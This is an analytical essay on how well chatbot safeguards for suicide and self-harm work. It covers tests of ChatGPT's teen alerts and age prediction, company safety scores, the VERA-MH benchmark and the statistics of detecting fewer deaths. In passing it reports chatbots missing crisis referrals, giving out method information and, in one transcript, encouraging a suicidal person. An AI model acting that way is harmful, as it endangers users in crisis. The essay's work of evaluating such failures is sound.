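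Two alerts for 251 serious prompts don't amount to a 1% detection rate, because several prompts could come from the same account and a parent doesn't need a new alert for each one. A message can also warrant showing the user a crisis line without being serious enough to alert a parent. Even so, a parent would expect an alert after an hour of explicit talk about suicide.

Only accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics produced alerts. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That design might make sense, because someone who has written about suicide for weeks is more likely to be in danger than someone who mentions it once. But it would miss a teenager who opens up for the first time during a crisis.

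The age-prediction system also failed. Accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejected the findings on alerts. It said that linking two accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. It argued that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. It has committed to alerting parents within an hour once accounts are linked.

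Common Sense Media answered that only some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, but that none produced timely alerts, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Tech Times UK reports that some had been linked for more than three hours. OpenAI says only that the process takes "several hours", so three hours may not have been long enough.

The delay could also explain part of the apparent effect of conversation history. Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations may have been linked to a parent the longest, in which case the institute can't easily separate the two causes. A better test would be to link a batch of accounts, wait several days and then start the conversations.

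The delay is a weakness even if OpenAI is right about it. Some parents will link an account because they are worried about that same evening, and they need to know that the alerts aren't working yet.

OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the period studied. This doesn't contradict the institute's finding, because if more teenagers were using ChatGPT or more of them were in distress, it could show more hotlines overall and still fail to show one in a quarter of the conversations that needed it.

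OpenAI's answer on age prediction is stronger. It said that it relies on several signals instead of a single statement because people lie or joke about their age. If the "many days" of testing came to less than two weeks, the system may not have finished its estimate. Still, believing a user who says they are 13 would do little harm during those two weeks. An adult misclassified this way would lose access to some adult content until they verified their age.

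On the day the assessment came out, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. In nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many chats end within five minutes anyway, so this figure means little without a comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media's industry funders include OpenAI. Common Sense Media still told parents to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether.

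### What invented teenagers can't show

Testing with simulated users has a serious limitation here, because OpenAI's systems use evidence that a tester can't easily fake. A real teenager's account has homework questions, a pattern of use around school hours and months of ordinary conversation. A new account used only to discuss crises may look unlike any real child's. The tests could therefore underestimate how well age prediction works for long-standing users.

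Tests with invented teenagers could also overestimate how well ChatGPT recognises distress, because testers who need to know whether an alert works have to make the danger reasonably clear. A real 14-year-old may make a joke, change the subject or mention the worst thing only once. A system that misses plain statements from an invented teenager would probably do no better with these less obvious signs.

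The published findings also include little information about false alarms. A chatbot that alerted a parent at every mention of sadness would have scored very well on the institute's main measures, even though families might soon have switched the alerts off.

### Which failures better models could fix

The table gives a rough judgement of how far a better model would help with each kind of failure.

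| Failure | Would a better model fix it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis referral after a clear statement | Mostly | The evidence is already in the message |
| Missing a private code or signs spread over a long conversation | Mostly | Some models can already connect earlier and later messages |
| Confusing passive thoughts with planning, or missing a hint | Partly | The same words can come from people in very different danger |
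| Treating a teenager as an adult | Partly | A new account gives little evidence, and the company decides how much it needs |
| Alerts that start hours late or don't repeat | No | The company's procedures cause these |
| No linked parent or trusted contact | No | Families and users have to sign up |
| Many false alarms for each real case | Partly | Even a very small error rate affects many people when real cases are rare |
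| Users who say nothing | No | No text exists for a model to detect |

Models have improved at the tasks in the first two rows. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI ran these automated tests itself and chose hard cases, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. But they do suggest that models needn't always miss a quarter of warranted referrals.

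Even if models keep improving, clinicians will still disagree about some replies. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a model that always satisfied one clinician would still fairly often give replies that another considered undesirable.

A more accurate model would reduce false alarms, but among a billion users, even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about a million, far more than a small team of reviewers could check. A company can reduce the reviewers' workload by asking users to opt in, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, or by limiting the automatic response to something harmless.

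The rarity of real cases also makes a detector's mistakes hard to find. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of users a week, a company would have to examine the conversations of about 67,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 real cases. Reviewing only the conversations its system flagged takes much less work, but would not reveal the users the system missed.

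## How anyone would know which safeguards work

A company could judge a safeguard by four outcomes, each harder to measure than the one before it:

1. The chatbot's replies follow a written policy.
2. More users contact someone who can help.
3. Fewer users harm themselves.
4. Fewer users die.

Almost all the evidence on chatbots is about what they wrote, such as referrals, refusals or harmful replies, rather than what happened to users. Stamatis and colleagues studied 20,000 real conversations, but they checked whether the app had shown crisis resources, not whether anyone used them. The evidence on whether users seek help comes mainly from surveys. There is little evidence on self-harm and deaths beyond users' own accounts and the lawsuits.

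Detecting more people at risk, or referring more of them to help, doesn't guarantee that fewer will harm themselves. In the ED-SAFE study, asking every emergency patient about suicide helped staff detect risk about twice as often but made little difference to later suicide attempts. A chatbot that always displays a hotline number would have a perfect referral rate even if nobody called, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that users can easily ignore these messages.

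### What OpenAI's compliance scores measure

OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations and uses them to train and grade its models. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned to follow the guides, but it doesn't show whether the guides are right.

OpenAI published three kinds of result in October 2025. The first was a rise in GPT-5's compliance from 77% to 91% on deliberately hard test conversations.

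Hard cases can reveal differences between models that easier tests miss. When Stamatis and colleagues ran seven models through four published safety tests, every model scored close to 100% on two of them. But if a company collects conversations that exposed its old model's weaknesses, a new model with different weaknesses will do better on them even if it is no safer overall.

OpenAI's second result was an estimate that non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in live conversations. The company did not give the rate before or after the drop. If 10% of replies had broken the rules, the rate fell to 3.5%, and if 1% had, it fell to 0.35%. With more than a million people a week writing about suicidal plans or intent, the remaining bad replies could number in the tens of thousands or only a few thousand. OpenAI had also added other safeguards around the same time, so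 the estimate can't show how much of the improvement came from the new model.

For the third result, clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, an older model. If two clinicians each approved half of the answers at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so their actual agreement of 71% to 77% was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The improvement is probably real, since the disagreements would affect both models' ratings, but a gain of a few points in an automated score may mean little.

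### More recent scores

AI companies report many of their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. The scores can be unstable. In an October 2025 card, OpenAI reported that its score for conversations about self-harm intent had risen from 0.874 with the August version of GPT-5 to 0.933 with the October version. The next month, in its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave both versions a score of 0.893.

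The improvement no longer appeared, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the test conversations or the AI model that graded the replies. On requests for self-harm instructions, the November card did show a gain between the two versions, from 0.858 to 0.943. GPT-5.1's standard version scored 0.909 on intent and 0.950 on instructions.

A more recent card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its self-harm tests. OpenAI ran the main tests without the additional safeguards used in ChatGPT, so the results reflect the model's own default behaviour.

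One set of test conversations is especially relevant to the choice between defaults and screening. In these, typically only the whole conversation reveals that the user may be in danger. OpenAI tested the model with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Comparing the two results shows only how much knowing more about the user improves what a system writes.

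In another test, an AI model plays a user who reacts to the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI reports the share of the chatbot's messages that are safe. A user in a crisis needs every reply to be safe, and this share can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 98% of messages are safe and errors are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 64% chance of including at least one unsafe reply. Errors probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make the true chance lower.

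In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely fixed this by changing the models' standing instructions on Claude.ai. Other companies' products that use these models don't necessarily include those instructions, so their users may not benefit.

Anthropic runs its tests of suicide-related replies without the model's standing instructions, to see how it behaves on its own. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved a clear risk. Google does not appear to have published comparable scores for Gemini.

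Companies have also begun to test how chatbots handle more than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that includes conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes it among the tests for those models. The test should make it easier to notice a chatbot that handles emergencies well but is cold or useless the rest of the time, though it still measures only replies and not what happens to users.

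### VERA-MH, an open test

Companies that write their own rules and grade themselves have a conflict of interest. VERA-MH is an attempt at a shared test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed it with clinicians and published the code.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a test in which an AI model plays a user based on one of 100 invented profiles, of which 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. They recommend two conversations for each profile, with up to 30 turns in each. A second AI model, the judge, then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, starting with the most serious faults.

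The judge rates five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour:

- whether it noticed a possible risk
- whether it asked about the risk
- whether it guided the user to human care
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept to the limits of what an AI should do

The judge rates each relevant aspect as best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm. It works through specific questions, so a developer can see which fault led to a bad rating.

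*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version with only ten profiles. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' majority view, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, even though they had more categories to choose from than OpenAI's clinicians.

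Specific questions probably helped the clinicians agree. But they had also trained together and all worked for Spring Health, which paid for the study, so outside clinicians might agree less. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The AI judge missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated as having high potential for harm, depending on which model was used.

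The results suggest that chatbots most need to get better at checking whether users are having suicidal thoughts or are unsafe. The judge found that the chatbots failed to check in half of the conversations and gave out information about possible methods in only 2%. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and newer models may ask more often.

The simulated users were less convincing. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and noticed that the users repeated themselves. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the intended level in only 37% of ratings. This matters because people who only hint at such thoughts are the hardest to recognise. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to reduce repetition.

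VERA-MH is better suited to testing defaults than to testing screening. It examines only the text of one conversation at a time, so it doesn't cover crisis banners, alerts or anything a system has learned from earlier chats. It also has only ten profiles of people who are not at risk, which produce 20 conversations. Even if a chatbot raised no false alarms in all 20, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. A company screening a billion users needs to measure error rates far below 1%.

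### How large a change in deaths anyone could detect

A fall in suicides would not by itself show that safeguards work, because the number varies from year to year by chance. According to figures that Belli and colleagues cite from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, more than 48,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2024.

If about *N* people die in a year, chance typically moves the count by about √*N*. The difference between two years varies by about √(2*N*), which is √(2/*N*) as a share of the yearly total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the change has to be about 2.8 times as large as this:

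smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √(2/*N*)

With 48,000 deaths a year, the result is 1.8%, or about 870 deaths. If refusing to describe methods prevents 0.5% of suicides, or about 240 a year (the earlier rough guess), researchers would need about 13 years of data on deaths before the change and another 13 after it to detect the effect.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes only chance affects the total. Official counts fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 5% in 2021, and chatbots can hardly explain either change. The effect of a single company's policy is even harder to detect. If a third of the people who die by suicide use a company's chatbot, and a new default cuts those users' risk by 3%, the national total falls by only 1%.

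A randomised trial avoids the problem of national trends, because both groups live through the same year. The formula then gives the number of deaths, or other events, that each group needs for researchers to detect a fractional change *r*:

*N* = 2 × (2.8/*r*)²

Detecting a 10% change requires about 1,570 events in each group. The table shows how many people that would take over one year. The first three rates come from evidence described earlier, and the last is a guess.

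| Outcome and group | Yearly rate | People per group to detect a 10% change | People per group to detect a 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide, Americans at average risk | 0.014% | 11 million | 1.1 billion |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 105,000 | 10 million |
| Suicide attempt, outpatients with thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day | 4% | 39,000 | 3.9 million |
| Contact with a crisis line, users who get a referral | 10% | 16,000 | 1.6 million |

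No hospital could run a trial with 22 million people, but ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could detect a 10% fall in deaths, if it could find out who had died. No organisation could detect a 1% fall. A default could prevent hundreds of deaths a year without any study ever confirming it, so failing to find an effect on deaths would be weak evidence against a safeguard with few drawbacks. It also wouldn't justify a company's claim that the safeguard saves lives.

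The same formula shows how large a change past trials could detect. In the trial of online programmes by Simon and colleagues, which had almost 19,000 participants, 162 of the patients who got usual care harmed themselves. With that many events, the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 31% or more.

### Why a list of cases can't give a rate

News reports and lawsuits list a growing number of people who died after long conversations with a chatbot. Many such deaths would happen even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. About 920 Americans die by suicide in an average week. If a third of them had used a chatbot that week, the list could grow by about 300 names every week.

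The actual list is much shorter, but this doesn't show that chatbots are safe. A death gets onto it only if someone finds the conversations, thinks they matter and tells a lawyer or a reporter. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned what she had told ChatGPT only because a friend looked on her laptop. Nobody knows how many similar conversations are still on locked phones. The list also omits people who are alive because of a chatbot.

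Researchers need to know how many users died by suicide and how many users there were to calculate a rate. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, they also need a fair comparison with people who did not use them or used them differently. Lonely or depressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so users who talk about suicide would probably have a higher death rate than other users even if the conversations lowered their risk.

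Individual cases are still useful for showing how a safeguard can fail. Doctors report suspected side effects of a new drug for the same reason. The reports can't measure how common a side effect is, but a few detailed ones can help researchers decide what to study. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, and a company should fix that without waiting for data on death rates.

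### Ways to test a default

The simplest test of a new default is a staggered rollout. A company could give the default to a random half of its accounts in January and to the rest in April. For three months, the two groups would differ only in the default. That is too short to study deaths, since detecting a 10% fall would require about 45 million people in each group. It may be long enough to study contact with crisis lines, or self-harm that users report in a survey.

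Testing a default through a rollout is ethical only if the company has real doubts about whether the default helps, or can't launch it for everyone at once anyway. The company should not delay a rule against encouraging suicide to run an experiment. A rollout is better suited to testing break reminders, less friendly personalities or a new limit on what the chatbot will discuss, all of which could plausibly do harm as well as good.

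Companies could also randomise the wording of referrals. Every user who mentions suicide would get help, but one group might see a crisis line number, another might also be asked what is stopping them from calling, and a third might get a suggestion to contact a friend. This design could show whether suggesting a friend leads people to reach out, which the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues could not. Crisis lines could give each version its own number or link and count contacts without identifying anyone.

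This is probably the easiest trial to justify because every version offers help. It still needs independent monitors who can stop it if one version leads to worse outcomes. Few people would have predicted the apparent harm from online skills training in the trial by Simon and colleagues, which is a reason both to run experiments and to be careful with them. A company that gives every user an untested message at once takes the same risk and learns much less.

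Users may reasonably object to being included in a trial without knowing it. Facebook researchers caused an outcry in 2014 when they reported that they had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds without asking them. A chatbot company could explain its trials publicly, let users opt out, and have an outside ethics committee approve each one.

Researchers could use state laws to test safeguards without needing any company's agreement. They could compare changes in states whose chatbot laws took effect early, such as New York and California, with changes in states that had no such law. This avoids the ethical problem of assigning people to groups, but the results may be hard to interpret. Companies may change their product nationwide, which would leave nothing to compare. Most of the laws also combine safer defaults with detection of users at risk, so a benefit could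 come from either.

State comparisons also involve too few deaths for researchers to learn much about suicide rates. California has about 4,000 suicides a year, so researchers could reliably detect only a change of at least about 6%, even before allowing for other trends. South Korea's pesticide ban appeared to have a far larger effect, but one estimate was still too uncertain to rule out no benefit. Calls to crisis lines and emergency visits for self-harm would be more promising outcomes to measure.

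### Ways to test screening

Screening is harder to test, because the obvious experiment would mean identifying people in danger and doing nothing for half of them. No ethics committee should approve that for people who seem to be in immediate danger. There are two better options.

The first method is to compare users on either side of a threshold. Suppose a system sends an alert when a user's risk score reaches 80. Users who score 79 and users who score 81 are probably in very similar danger, but the system sends alerts only about those who score 81. If the users who score 81 do better over the next few months than those who score 79, the alerts probably helped. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't take help away from anyone, but it measures the effect of alerts only for people near the threshold, not for those in clear emergencies.

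The second option is for OpenAI to invite a random group of adults to set up a trusted contact, while leaving the feature available to everyone else. It could then compare everyone it invited with everyone it did not. Comparing people who signed up with people who did not would be misleading, because people with a friend they trust may already be safer.

However, few people may accept the invitation. If it leads only 5% of users to sign up, and they are at ordinary risk, the average benefit across everyone invited is 20 times smaller than if everyone had signed up, so the trial needs 400 times as many people. Inviting users after they mention low mood would reduce this problem, but that trial would already involve some screening.

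### Hospital records and conversation logs

All these designs depend on learning what happened to users after they closed the chat. One way is to link accounts to hospital and coroners' records. A company could ask users for permission, and an independent body could search the records for the names of those who agreed. That body would then give researchers the results without names, and tell the company only the totals.

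Requiring consent protects users, but people who are afraid of an alert are unlikely to agree, and they may be the ones a study of screening most needs. Linkage would also give researchers few deaths to study. If five million Americans at average risk gave permission, about 700 of them would die by suicide in a year. A study that split the five million into two equal groups could detect a change of about 21% in the suicide rate. Hospital treatment for self-harm is much more common, so researchers could study it with fewer people.

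Researchers could also use coroners' records to identify people who died, ask their families for access to their chatbot conversations, and compare these with the conversations of similar people who are still alive. This needs far fewer people than a trial, because it starts with the deaths. But the families who agree may be those who already blame the chatbot, and the person who died can't consent.

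Outside researchers also need access to ordinary logs. In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants broadly agreed it isn't enough for companies to grade their own systems against their own rules. Another theme was the need for a trusted third party that could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers.

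A random sample of conversations would show how often the chatbot breaks its default rules in ordinary use, and could reveal people at risk whom screening missed. Most people would not expect strangers to read such conversations, even with names removed, and the details of someone's life can identify them. Researchers should therefore work inside a secure system and take away only counts, which would be much easier to defend than publishing the conversations.

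### What each strategy leaves unmeasured

The missing measure for safer defaults is displacement, meaning where users go when they leave. A company can see that users have left, but not whether they went to a friend, a safer chatbot or a worse one, so an improvement in its own figures may be misleading.

Researchers could measure displacement by recruiting volunteers who agree to share which chatbots they use and what those chatbots tell them. They would count harmful replies per person across every chatbot, instead of per conversation on one of them. In a staggered rollout, they would also have to follow people who quit and count them in the group they started in. Volunteers may behave differently from people who want to hide what they are doing, so the estimate may be rough, but it would still be useful.

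Screening still lacks a measure of the harm to people whom the system flags by mistake. A company with human reviewers already knows how often they reject a flag, and could publish that number. Reviewers will also wrongly approve some flags, and only the people involved can say what happened next. An independent group could contact flagged users a few weeks later and ask whether the police came, whether anyone punished them, and whether they still feel able to talk about suicidal thoughts.

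Users who scored just below the threshold would make a good comparison group, since some flagged users would have had a bad month anyway. The survey would probably underestimate the harm, because the people a false alarm hurt most may be the least willing to answer more questions about it.
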